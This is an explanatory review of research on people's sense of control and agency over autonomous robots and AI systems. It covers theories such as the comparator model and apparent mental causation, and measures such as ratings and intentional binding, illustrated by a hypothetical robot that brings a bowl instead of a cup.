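# Sense of control over autonomous systems: how it is lost and restored when a system behaves unexpectedly

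## What is a sense of control, and how does the mind arrive at it?

A sense of control is a person's feeling that what happens depends on what they do. People have it, to varying degrees, over their own hands, a light switch, a car on cruise control, and machines that work out part of a task themselves, such as robots and AI agents. Psychologists have mostly studied it in the laboratory, with button presses and cursors. Designers care about it because users want it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) cites an old rule of interface design that people strongly want to feel in charge of a system and to see it respond to them.

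Machines that act partly on their own make it harder for users to feel in control. Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen, and two minutes later it comes back with a bowl. The robot responded to the request but did not do what the user asked. How far the user now feels in control, and why, depends on what that feeling consists of and how the mind produces it.

### Feeling, fact and some neighbouring ideas

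For the user of a robot, sense of control means the feeling that what the robot does depends on what they do. Many researchers call this "perceived control". Hinds, who studied it in people working with computers, defined it as the perception that one's behaviour makes a significant difference to outcomes, both by bringing about wanted events and by preventing unwanted ones. By this definition, a user who cannot get the robot to bring a cup, but can make it stop immediately by saying "stop", has lost only part of their perceived control.

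Laboratory psychologists more often write of a sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, gives the current definition as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, separate these two layers into body agency, which concerns one's own movements, and external agency, which concerns events beyond the body. The bowl does not affect the user's body agency, because their voice did what they wanted. Only external agency is in doubt, and Wen and colleagues consider it the less robust and more flexible of the two. Kong proposes a third layer, the experience of having made the decision oneself, because generative AI can shape a choice before the person acts. If the robot suggests the blue mug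 and the user nods, the robot does exactly what the user decided, but the user played a smaller part in making that decision.

The sense of agency also includes more than a feeling of control. *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency* (Pacherie, 2007) divides it into three experiences: that one's intention caused the action, that one started it, and that one controls how it goes. A person can start an action and then lose control of it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) concentrates on control because, when a system makes decisions, people tend to credit the system with initiating the action. It is still an open question whether the human operator feels any control over the action's effects.

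Actual control is the influence a user has over what the system does, regardless of how much control they feel. Users can feel more or less control than they have. Pagliari and colleagues remark that people working with automated systems commonly feel in control without having any objective control.

Three other ideas are easy to confuse with the sense of control. Self-efficacy is confidence in one's own ability. A user may be confident that they know how to instruct robots and still feel that a particular robot is not responding to their instructions. Locus of control is a general belief about whether the events of one's life come mainly from oneself or from outside, and one incident with a robot is unlikely to change it. Autonomy, in self-determination theory, is a psychological need that people satisfy when they act willingly and endorse what they are doing. If a doctor has ordered someone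 to drink a glass of water every hour and a robot fetches each glass on command, that person could feel full control over the robot but little autonomy.

It is unclear how autonomy in this sense relates to the sense of agency. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review by Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), found 22 empirical studies from 2011 to early 2024 on one or the other. Studies of autonomy used questionnaires built on self-determination theory, studies of agency mostly used methods from neuroscience, and hardly any combined the two. According to the review, it is still an open question whether people must feel that they are the agents of their actions before they can feel that those actions express their values.

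### Contingency: a number for actual control

Psychologists express how much an action matters to an event as a contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(event | the user acts) − P(event | the user does not act)

ΔP is the probability of an event when the user acts minus its probability when they do not. Suppose the event is a cup arriving within five minutes, and the numbers are invented. An obedient robot brings a cup with probability 0.9 when the user asks for one and 0.1 when the user says nothing, so its ΔP is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An erratic robot brings a cup with probability 0.6 when the user asks and 0.4 when they do not, so its ΔP is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The erratic robot still brings a cup on most of the occasions when the user asks, but asking makes little difference to whether one arrives.

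Control is different from good service, as two more invented examples show. A robot that brings a cup every five minutes, whether or not its owner asks, scores 1 − 1 = 0 because asking makes no difference, even though the owner always has a cup. A robot that brings cups mainly when nobody asks scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, but an owner who noticed the pattern could get cups quite dependably by not asking.

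The sense of control follows ΔP to some extent. Limerick and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the statistical relation between actions and effects changed the sense of agency. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017), a set of experiments in which participants moved a cursor, found that the actual statistical relation between an action and its immediate outcome remained the most important of the cues it examined. But people don't perceive ΔP directly. It is the difference between how often an outcome occurs with an action and how often it occurs without it, and a user who asks every time they want a cup never learns how often one would have come anyway. The mind has to rely on something else, and theories differ over what that is.

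### Comparing what was predicted with what happened

The comparator model comes from research on movement. When a person picks up a cup, an inverse model works out a motor command from their current state and the state they want. A forward model then uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will look and feel like. A comparator compares this prediction with the actual sensory feedback, and any discrepancy is used to correct the movement while it is under way. In the theory of agency, according to *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012), a match also leads a person to recognise the event as their own doing, while a mismatch marks it as external and weakens or abolishes the sense of agency.

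A good deal of evidence fits this account. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews experiments in which people moved a joystick and watched a virtual hand move slightly late or at a slightly wrong angle. The larger the distortion, the less the participants felt that the movement was theirs. The comparison seems to happen mostly outside awareness. In a drawing experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod, which Pacherie discusses, participants traced a line to a target without seeing their hand, while a computer bent the visible line a little further to one side from trial to trial. They corrected for the bend without knowing it and misjudged where their hand had gone. They noticed the bias and began to correct on purpose only when it passed about 14 degrees on average. Chambon and colleagues conclude that people seldom have a vivid experience of agency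 and mainly notice its failures. Someone whose robot has brought cups all week probably feels nothing in particular about controlling it until it brings a bowl instead.

But the comparator model does not easily explain a sense of control over the bowl. The user in the armchair sent motor commands only to the muscles of speech, and the accompanying forward model can predict the sound of the user's own voice but not the movement of the bowl. Wen and colleagues conclude that the comparator model explains body agency well but is usually insufficient for external agency. They cite an experiment in which people felt some agency over another person's movements after hearing instructions that described those movements in advance, though they had issued no motor command of their own. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (January 2026) likewise warns against assuming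 that copies of motor commands underlie predictions about events beyond the body. There is also evidence against the model's account of body agency. *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grunbaum, 2018) reports two experiments that should have produced an illusory sense of agency if the model were right, but did not.

One response is to keep the comparison but not tie it to muscle movements. Wen and colleagues suggest that when a driver shares control with an automated car, the comparison that matters may be a higher-level one, between the car's movement and what the driver intended. Pacherie had already described such levels, each with its own kind of intention and its own kind of control. Motor control is the fine adjustment of a movement. Situational control concerns the action as the person perceives it in its surroundings, and the feeling of it depends on whether the perceived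 effects match the expected ones. Rational control concerns the overall plan, and the feeling of it depends on whether the steps of the plan have the consequences the person had in mind. At each level, the sense of control grows stronger as the match improves.

Pacherie was writing about people's own bodily actions, but the scheme extends well to a robot. The user in the armchair keeps motor control over their voice but loses situational control when the robot turns to the wrong cupboard or holds out a bowl. Whether they also lose rational control depends on why they wanted the cup. If they were thirsty and can drink from the bowl, they keep rational control. They can also have situational control without rational control, as when the robot brings the exact cup it was sent for and the user remembers that they had wanted soup. Pacherie likewise notes that perfect situational control of a bodily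 action does not make up for a badly thought-out plan, and that a person may reach a goal despite clumsy execution.

Two more of Pacherie's distinctions apply to surprises. First, when motor control fails, people are aware only that something is wrong, but when situational or rational control fails, they can also tell what is wrong. A user who sees a bowl knows what went wrong, while a user who drives the robot by joystick and finds it slightly sluggish may just feel uneasy. Second, "sense of control" can mean the feeling of being in control or the feeling of having to exert control. Usually one rises as the other falls. The user who repeats the order, rewords it and finally points at the shelf feels less in control and is working harder to control the robot. Pacherie holds that such effort can sharpen people's awareness that they are acting, even while things go badly.

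### Taking one's own thought for the cause

A rival theory starts from the observation that people never perceive their intentions causing anything, whether a movement of their own arm or an event in the world. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, proposed that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move, just before it does. If this happened again later, most people would begin to feel that they were somehow moving the branch.

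The feeling would vanish if any of the theory's three conditions were not met. *Priority* means that the thought must come before the event, at a suitable interval; if the limb had already moved, the thought would merely be a perception of the movement. *Consistency* means that the thought must fit the event; thinking about the limb would not make people feel that they had caused a nearby chicken to fall over. *Exclusivity* means that there must be no other apparent cause, such as a passing lumberjack shaking the tree. Wegner and Wheatley were mainly concerned with actions. Aarts and colleagues (2005) applied the idea to effects in the world, arguing that people feel they caused an effect when the effect they perceive matches the one they expected or desired. A robot in the kitchen is then much like the tree limb, because the user thinks of a cup and the robot, across the house, starts to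 move.

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with 51 students. Each student shared a computer mouse with a confederate, whom the student took for another participant, and together they moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty toys. About every half minute, music signalled them to stop the cursor and rate how far they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100 per cent. On four trials the confederate, secretly instructed, forced the cursor to stop on a toy named over the student's headphones. The student heard the name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On average, students rated these forced stops as 52 per cent intended, close to the 56 per cent they gave to stops they had been free to make. Ratings were higher when the name came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. When the stops were not forced, students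 had not tended to stop near the toys they heard named, so they probably did not help to cause the forced stops.

The result shows that a well-timed thought can strengthen a person's feeling of having caused something that another person did, but the evidence is modest. Some forced stops went wrong, which left between 27 and 40 usable answers at each interval, and the effect was statistically significant, but not by much. The experiment also didn't vary consistency or exclusivity. The thought always fitted the stop, and the partner's hand was on the board by design, to keep it unclear who had caused the stop.

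In the bowl example, priority holds because the user thought of a cup before the robot moved, but consistency fails. Exclusivity is also doubtful, because the robot itself is an obvious rival cause. By this theory, a machine that appears to decide things for itself should reduce felt control even when it brings the cup. Wegner and Wheatley describe an experiment by Wegner and Fuller that shows how readily people credit others with their own actions. Participants answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys on behalf of a partner whose fingers lay on top of theirs. The partner heard no questions and contributed nothing. Participants answered 87 per cent correctly, yet attributed 37 per cent of the influence on the answers to the partner.

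Delay can also weaken the sense of control. Wegner and Wheatley guess that a thought supports the feeling of will only while it is still in mind, which is about 3 seconds if the link between thought and action is perceptual and perhaps 30 if short-term memory can connect them. A robot that takes two minutes exceeds both limits unless the user keeps thinking about the cup or thinks of it again when the robot appears.

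The theory also explains how people can feel more control than the contingency warrants. People who attempt something generally picture success, so each success matches a prior thought. Wegner and Wheatley cite a finding by Jenkins and Ward that more frequent success by itself strengthens the impression of causing it. For example, if a robot brings a cup with probability 0.8 whether or not its owner asks, ΔP is zero. When the owner does ask, the cup will still usually follow the thought of it, which can encourage an illusion of control.

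Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, object that an inference drawn after the event comes too late and is too error-prone to fully explain the sense of agency. Perception requires continuously distinguishing self-caused changes from external ones, and crickets do this, presumably without any concepts for drawing inferences. They therefore distinguish a *feeling of agency*, the automatic registration that an event is one's own doing, from a *judgement of agency*, the belief one forms about who did it. The comparator model mainly explains the feeling, while Wegner's conditions mainly explain the judgement. The objection is strong for a person moving their own hand, but weaker for the user in the armchair, who has two minutes to think and for whom the question of who controls the robot is largely one of judgement.

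### Weighing the cues

If each theory covers cases that the other misses, the mind may use both kinds of evidence. Synofzik and colleagues, and Moore and Fletcher, propose that it combines several cues to agency and gives each a weight according to its reliability. Reliability in this context means precision, how little a cue varies when nothing has really changed, and has nothing to do with how often the robot gets its job right. The idea comes from research on perception, where people judging the size of an object rely mainly on sight and shift towards touch when an experimenter blurs the view. For two cues *s*₁ and *s*₂ with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the rule is

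estimate = w₁*s*₁ + w₂*s*₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

In this example with invented numbers, 0 means "not my doing" and 1 means "entirely my doing". The user remembers giving a clear order, a cue that points to 0.8 with a variance of 0.04. The bowl on the tray points to 0.2 with a variance of 0.01. The order therefore gets a weight of 0.2 and the bowl a weight of 0.8, which gives a combined estimate of 0.32. In a dim room, where the user can barely see what the robot is carrying, the variance for the bowl might rise to 0.04. The weights would then be equal, and the estimate of control would rise to 0.5 because the evidence against it had become less reliable.

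Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version, which adds what the person believed beforehand:

P(my doing | cues) = P(cues | my doing) × P(my doing) / P(cues)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot following orders mishears and makes a bowl instead of a cup with probability 0.05, while a robot going its own way makes a bowl with probability 0.5. A user who has received many cups starts out 0.9 sure that the robot follows orders, and one bowl lowers that confidence to about 0.47. A newcomer who starts at 0.5 drops to 0.09 after one bowl. The experienced user's confidence falls that low only after a second bowl. On this account, the effect of a surprise on felt control is not fixed and should depend a good deal on the user's history with the machine.

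Some of the evidence comes from a study, described by Moore and Fletcher, of seven patients whose brains surgeons stimulated directly. Strong stimulation of a region in the parietal cortex convinced patients that they had moved when they had not. Stimulation of a region in the premotor cortex made them move without any sense of having done so. In the first case, a comparator had no movement to compare, so the experience must have come from an internal signal of intention alone. Other evidence comes from a priming experiment, in which participants heard a tone beforehand that matched the effect of their movement. The tone changed the results more when a machine moved their finger than when they moved it themselves, as one would expect if people rely on external cues when internal ones are missing. However, the experiment used intentional binding as its measure, the apparent shortening of the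 time between a voluntary action and its effect, and Synofzik and colleagues caution that binding may reflect the perception of causes in general.

Moore and Fletcher themselves call the support for cue weighting indirect, and suggest varying the reliability of two agency cues independently, as perception researchers have done. Unless reliability is fixed in advance, researchers can make the theory fit almost any result by choosing the weights afterwards. It is also unclear how literally to take the averaging, which makes sense when two cues measure one quantity in the same units, as seen size and felt size do. A remembered order and a bowl can be averaged only if the mind has first turned both into evidence about who caused the outcome.

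### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts predict that the bowl lowers felt control, so that example can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ if the robot, unasked, brings a cup just as the user is thinking how nice some tea would be. On a strict comparator account, the user has no sense of agency, because without a command there is no prediction to match. On Wegner's theory, the user had a prior and consistent thought, so they might have a slight sense of having caused the cup to arrive, provided the robot doesn't seem the obvious cause. Cue weighting predicts something in between, because without a command the sense of agency depends entirely on external cues.

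A robot might fetch the right cup but take an unexpected route through the bedroom. Evidence from studies without robots suggests that its owner might still feel in control. Wen and colleagues report that people feel strong agency when they reach an intended goal, even if the movement on the way there defied their predictions. Limerick and colleagues cite work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over fine movement stopped affecting the sense of agency once people had control over the goal. These findings would be hard to explain with a theory that counted every mismatch between expectation and outcome equally.

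The deepest disagreement is about when the feeling of agency forms. Chambon and colleagues point out that, under the comparator model, people can't feel agency over an event until the brain has registered it, because the brain has to compare the event with its prediction. In Wegner's account, people also infer their agency only after the event. Chambon and colleagues argue that part of the feeling forms earlier, while a person is choosing what to do.

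Their main evidence is an experiment by Wenke and colleagues, in which participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before it appeared, a smaller arrow flashed too briefly for them to see, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. Each press produced a patch of colour, and at the end of a block participants rated how much control they had felt over the different colours. Hidden arrows that matched the response made choosing easier, and participants felt more control over the colours that followed. The key presses predicted the colours equally well in both conditions, and the hidden arrows gave no clue to which colour would appear.

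The ease of choosing an action seems to contribute directly to the sense of control, rather than through participants noticing that they are quicker on easy trials. Chambon and Haggard ruled out that explanation by lengthening a gap in the sequence, which reverses the usual effect on speed. Participants were now slower and made more mistakes after agreeing arrows, but still felt more control. Ease of choosing is often a sound rule of thumb, since people who know at once what to do are generally in situations they can handle. But it has no bearing on what the action will achieve, and the 2017 cursor experiments, which also found an effect of easy selection, found that it mattered less than the real relation between action and outcome.

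Prediction alone can also produce the feeling of control. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Moore and Haggard in which a key press produced a tone with either high or low probability. When the tone was likely, intentional binding appeared even on trials where no tone came. When it was unlikely, binding appeared only if the tone sounded. The feeling need not always arise at the same point, since a strong expectation can produce it early, but it depends on the result when the expectation is weak. Recent reviews tend toward a similar view. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, from May 2026, treats the comparator model and Wegner's theory as complementary, and says their relative weight depends on whether the task calls for an immediate experience or a retrospective evaluation.

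In the armchair example, this predicts that the owner of a reliable robot should feel in control as soon as they have spoken, particularly if the right words came easily, while the owner of an erratic one should feel little control until they see what is on the tray. The laboratory effects concern fractions of a second, however, and may not hold over a two-minute trip to the kitchen. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask users to rate their sense of control twice, as the robot leaves and when it returns, because a single rating after the delivery would mix what they felt on giving the order with their judgement after seeing the bowl.

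## How is the sense of control measured?

The simplest way to find out whether people feel in control of a robot is to ask them, which gives what psychologists call an explicit rating. Many psychologists also use intentional binding, an indirect measure in which participants judge a short time interval without any mention of control. The two methods do not always give the same result, and psychologists dispute what binding measures.

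### Asking people

The shortest self-report measure is a single question. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, had people press a key that changed the colour of a picture on a screen. After about one trial in six, participants marked on a line, from "not at all" to "a lot", how responsible they had felt for the change. A question this short is easy to repeat, but the answer depends heavily on its wording. For example, a user whose robot has delivered a bowl may agree that their order caused the robot to go to the kitchen, but deny that they controlled what it brought back or were responsible for the bowl.

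A short scale combines answers to several questions, so the result depends less on the wording of any one. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), a study of human-robot collaboration, participants rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I have the feeling that I can control the movements of the machine" and one about whether their actions had caused those movements. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, averaged the answers to six questions. Respondents expected to feel most agency over a robot they controlled themselves and second most over one they had programmed. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a fully autonomous robot and one that a third party would operate remotely.

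The six questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85. This index measures how closely people's answers to a set of questions are related, and its usual maximum is 1. For six questions, 0.85 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of questions. The questions therefore have something in common, but it may not be control, because people who like a robot might rate it highly on all six.

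According to *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020), Meerbeek and colleagues adapted Hinds's questionnaire on perceived control for a robot study in 2008. A scale that follows Hinds's definition closely needs separate statements about causing events and preventing them, because a user who can do only one of the two would have to give a compromise answer to a single question about both.

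Some questionnaires measure control together with related ideas. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of a system for refining a robot's plans, participants rated five statements about autonomy. One was "The system let me be in control of what I did". The other four concerned choices, decisions and doing things one's own way, so a user could score high on the scale without feeling much control. A separate questionnaire included an item on predictability. This separation is useful because a person can predict what a robot will do and still be unable to change it.

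Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, asked people to rate 13 statements from 1 to 7 about their lives in general rather than a particular task. Examples are "I am in full control of what I do" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me". Based on answers from 236 people, the statements fell into two groups, which Tapal and colleagues named the sense of positive agency and the sense of negative agency. Scores on the two correlated at only −0.39, so some people score high on both. When 91 of the participants answered again two months later, their new scores correlated with their first ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency.

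This stability is useful in a measure of someone's general outlook, but it makes the scale unsuitable for measuring how one bowl affected a user's sense of control. The Sense of Agency Rating Scale is better suited to that. It was developed for hypnosis, and *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* adapted it for virtual reality. People rate ten statements about one specific experience, such as "My experiences and actions were under my control".

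All these ratings are open to two problems described in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (2019): participants may answer as they think the experimenter expects, and asking them to reflect on their agency may change the experience. For example, someone who is asked about control after watching a robot disobey can easily guess which answer the experimenter expects.

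### Timing a press and a tone

In a binding experiment, the participant presses a key, a tone follows after a short delay, and the participant estimates how long the delay was. Some experimenters ask for a number of milliseconds. Others ask participants to hold down a key for as long as the delay seemed to last. Take an invented trial with a true delay of 750 ms, which the participant estimates at 600 ms:

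error = estimate − true delay = 600 − 750 = −150 ms

The delay seemed 150 ms shorter than it was. But people misjudge short intervals for many reasons unrelated to agency, so the experimenter needs a control condition. In it, the same person judges the same delay without having caused the tone, for example between two tones that the computer plays. If the error there is −70 ms, the binding effect is −150 − (−70) = −80 ms, so only 80 ms of the shortening could reflect the action. Some researchers subtract the other way round, so that a positive score indicates binding.

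Raw errors can be misleading. In the first experiment by Gutzeit and colleagues, 40 participants underestimated the interval by an average of 149 ms when they had pressed a key. They still underestimated it by 79 ms when they only watched a picture appear and change colour, so more than half of the apparent compression occurred without any action. Participants can also overestimate the interval. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) describes an experiment in which the delays averaged 300 ms and participants' estimates averaged more than 400 ms in every condition, so only the differences between conditions were informative.

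An older version of the procedure uses a clock with a fast-moving hand. The July 2026 review *Decoding time from space* describes how participants report where the hand was when they pressed the key or heard the sound. They do this with each event alone and with the press followed by the sound about 250 ms later. People typically report the press as later and the sound as earlier when the two occur together than when each occurs alone. An experimenter can therefore tell whether the perceived time of the action or of its effect has shifted, which they can't tell from a single estimate of the interval.

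Binding has several advantages for studying how people use machines. Limerick and colleagues point out that it measures degrees of agency, whereas a yes-or-no question yields only "me" or "not me", and that it works at the sub-second timescale of much computer use. Participants are also less likely to guess what answer the experimenter hopes for, since they only judge time. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which binding was stronger when people produced a beep by tapping their own arm than when they pressed a button.

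### One experiment, two measures

Barlas and Kopp used both methods on the same 22 people. On each trial, a screen showed between one and four arrowheads, and participants pressed a matching key on a pad with four arrow keys. With one arrowhead they had to press that key, while with four they could press any key. An arrow then appeared in a central square, pointing the same way as the pressed key on a random half of the trials and a different way on the rest. In one block participants estimated the delay before the arrow appeared, and in another they rated from 1 to 6 how much control they had felt over the change in the square.

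| Condition | Mean estimate of the delay | Mean control rating |
|---|---|---|
| One option | 432 ms | 3.32 |
| Two options | 419 ms | 3.50 |
| Three options | 413 ms | 3.70 |
| Four options | 407 ms | 3.87 |
| Arrow matched the key | 413 ms | 4.40 |
| Arrow did not match the key | 421 ms | 2.80 |

More options and a matching arrow both shortened the estimates, which indicates stronger binding, and both raised the ratings. Going from one option to four shortened the estimates by 25 ms, about three times the effect of a match, while a match raised the ratings by 1.6 points, about three times the effect of the extra options. The effect of a match on binding was barely significant, and earlier experiments with arbitrary outcomes, such as coloured squares, had found none. Barlas and Kopp suggest that a mismatch may weaken binding only when the outcome is meaningfully related to the action, as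 an arrow is to an arrow key.

The effects of choice and of whether the arrow matched also appeared to be independent. Barlas and Kopp had expected choice to matter more when the arrow did not match, because the theory of cue weighting predicts that people would then rely more on the cues they had before acting. They found no sign of this in either measure. However, a sample of 22 people is small for detecting such an interaction, and an earlier experiment by Sidarus and colleagues had found one between how easy an action was to select and how expected its result was. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against cue weighting.

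The ratings also show that felt control can differ from actual control. Each press had a 50% chance of producing a matching arrow, so participants had no more influence on trials that turned out well than on trials that did not. Yet their ratings differed by almost a third of the scale between the two. Participants seem to have based their ratings largely on what had just happened, rather than on how reliably the keys worked.

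### Does binding measure agency?

Psychologists who treat binding as a measure of agency believe that intending an action makes the action and its effect seem closer together in time. Critics think the same happens with any two events that people see as cause and effect, or group together for some other reason. If the critics are right, a person could show strong binding while feeling little or no control.

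Early support for the role of intention came from involuntary movements, which experimenters can produce with a magnetic pulse to the brain. Limerick and colleagues report that when participants moved involuntarily, the interval before the effect seemed longer than it was. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) argues that a theory based on perceived causes explains this result at least as well, because people have little reason to think that a sudden twitch caused a tone. Participants also could not predict when a twitch would come, and Gutzeit and colleagues cite work by Kirsch and colleagues in which the difference between voluntary and involuntary movements disappeared once both were equally predictable.

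In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was equally strong when they pressed the button and when they watched the hand press it, although participants in a follow-up experiment reported more agency over their own presses. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding reflects perceived causality.

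Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, failed to reproduce this result. In three experiments with 26 people each, participants judged the delay after their own press to be shorter than the delay after the virtual hand's press, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. The third experiment followed the original closely, including replaying each participant's own recorded hand movements. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that the earlier study missed the effect because people's estimates drifted towards the average, but their data did not support this. They now tentatively attribute the discrepancy to less precise hand tracking. Their study is the best recent evidence that intention matters, but participants moved their hands when they pressed the button and kept still when they watched, so the difference could come from moving.

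Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events, and made all three about equally predictable. The interval before the effect seemed shorter to participants after either kind of movement than after an external event, but no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one.

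Gutzeit and colleagues kept the voluntary key press but reduced the feeling of control. In their second experiment, some pictures constantly changed colour at random. Pressing the key for one of these triggered one last change after a short delay, but it looked like another random change. Participants gave an average responsibility rating of 26 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a white picture that turned yellow after they pressed its key. Binding hardly differed, with participants underestimating the interval by 143 ms when they felt little control and by 131 ms when they felt a good deal. A calculation that Gutzeit and colleagues added afterwards favoured no difference over the expected effect by about seven to one.

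Perceived causality cannot easily explain the compression either, because participants did not feel that they had caused the last random change. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may group a press and the next event simply because both belong to the same trial. One possible objection is that participants still felt some control over the random pictures. But the quarter of participants with the lowest agency ratings also showed no difference in binding, although this group had only ten people and the evidence was weak.

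Defenders of binding can point to studies in which people press a key in every condition and binding still varies. In Barlas and Kopp's study it varied with choice, and in Berberian's flight task it fell as automation rose. These differences are more informative than a difference between acting and watching, because movement alone cannot explain them. Attention might explain them, since some theories of timing predict that an interval seems shorter when a task takes up more of a person's attention. A display with four arrowheads may do so, although Barlas and Kopp's participants responded about equally fast whatever the number of options. Gutzeit and colleagues found no effect of free choice on binding.

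*Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, from December 2025, says the exact relation between binding and agency is still debated. Researchers continue to use the method, however. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, published in June 2026, participants in virtual reality switched on a lightbulb by pressing a button themselves or letting the experimenter press their finger on it. After each trial, they estimated the delay and rated how much they had caused the light to come on. This lets researchers compare the two answers trial by trial, which Barlas and Kopp's separate blocks did not allow.

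Whatever binding measures, it is unreliable for individuals. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome, although both groups as a whole showed the usual effect. The clock and the interval estimate may also measure different things. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a finding by Siebertz and Jansen that people's scores on the two do not correlate.

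### Two traditions in research on robots

Studies of robots also differ in the measures they use. Glawe and colleagues reviewed 22 such studies, and none of the 15 on autonomy used binding. Of the seven on the sense of agency, five used binding and three used ratings, with one using both. Only two articles in the review used the same questionnaire, and two of the three agency studies with ratings relied on a single question about control.

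Three of the five binding studies asked participants to estimate an interval, and two used a clock. Two of the five treated the estimated interval itself as the measure of agency, while the others subtracted a baseline without human action. Comparing raw estimates between two robots can still be sound if everything else is the same, but it cannot show how much binding occurred with either robot.

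This makes it hard to combine findings. Two experiments in the review reported that people felt less agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone, but one used binding and the other a rating, so they may have measured different things. In another study, pedestrians reported more agency when a delivery robot displayed its own predicted path, and less when it displayed the path it predicted for them. That study used a questionnaire covering free will, responsibility and planning as well as control, and nobody knows whether binding would have changed too. Glawe and colleagues found no clear overall trend for any group of factors, such as a robot's human likeness or its way of communicating, though they did not formally assess the quality of the studies. They identify perceived control as the element that the two traditions share. Researchers could begin to connect the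 traditions by asking participants directly about perceived control and measuring binding and autonomy in the same study.

### Measuring the effect of a bowl

An experimenter who wants to measure how much the user in the armchair lost their sense of control when the robot brought a bowl can't use the usual binding procedure, because the trip takes two minutes and the procedure uses delays of less than a second. The experimenter could shorten the task so that the user presses a button and, 400 ms later, a robot arm lifts either the cup or the bowl. But measuring binding takes many trials (Barlas and Kopp needed 288 from each person), and the bowl would no longer surprise a user who had seen it a hundred times. If the delay did seem longer before a bowl, the experimenter would also have to show that the surprise had not just disturbed the user's sense of time.

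A rating suits the real situation better because the user can give it once, right after the first bowl. Separate questions should cover whether the user expected the bowl and how satisfied they are with it. Otherwise, a low score could reflect surprise or annoyance as easily as a loss of control. The rating statements should also distinguish between starting the robot and deciding what it brings. Researchers can use the Sense of Agency Scale beforehand to check whether people who generally feel little agency react differently to the same bowl.

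None of these measures shows how much control the user actually had. To estimate that, the experimenter has to record what the robot brings on many occasions, including some when the user asks for nothing, and calculate ΔP from those records.

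## How do experimenters take control away, and how do they show that it worked?

To study how people react to losing control, an experimenter has to make them lose it, or at least feel that they have. Psychologists call this a manipulation. In the example of the robot and the armchair, the obvious manipulation is to have the robot bring a cup to half of the participants and a bowl to the rest. But a bowl may also annoy people, make them think the robot is faulty and leave them unsure what it will do next. If the participants who got a bowl later say they dislike the robot, any of these reactions could be the reason.

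The usual methods of lowering people's sense of control all have side effects of this kind. Some methods lower actual control (ΔP), while others change only what people believe or remember. Removing actual control does not always remove the feeling of control.

### Rigged feedback

One method is to give people feedback that does not depend on their answers. Participants see a few patterns at a time and try to work out which feature, such as a colour or a shape, the experimenter has chosen as correct. After each choice, the screen shows "correct" or "wrong". One group gets accurate feedback, while the other gets feedback from a list the experimenter drew up beforehand.

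If "wrong" appears often on the list, participants lose control and fail at the same time. The table gives invented numbers for a task with four patterns to choose from. ΔP here is the probability of the feedback "correct" after a right choice minus the probability of the same feedback after a wrong one.

| Condition | "Correct" after a right choice | "Correct" after a wrong choice | ΔP | "Correct" overall |
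|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest feedback, easy task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Honest feedback, hard task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Rigged feedback, mostly negative | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| Rigged feedback, mostly positive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |

Participants given mostly negative rigged feedback differ from those given honest feedback on the easy task in both ΔP and success rate. If the rigged-feedback group ends up gloomy, they may be reacting to failure rather than to a loss of control. The better comparison is with honest feedback on the hard task, because those participants see "wrong" just as often but their choices still determine the feedback. With all four groups, the experimenter can estimate the effect of losing control separately for people who mostly succeed and people who mostly fail.

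Even with four groups, the experimenter has to measure felt control in each group and can't infer it from ΔP. Participants with the hard task may also feel little control, because they can't find the right answer. Those with negative rigged feedback don't know about the list and may conclude that they are bad at the task, which is a loss of self-efficacy. Mostly positive feedback may leave people feeling in control although they have none, much as arrows that matched by chance raised control ratings in Barlas and Kopp's experiment.

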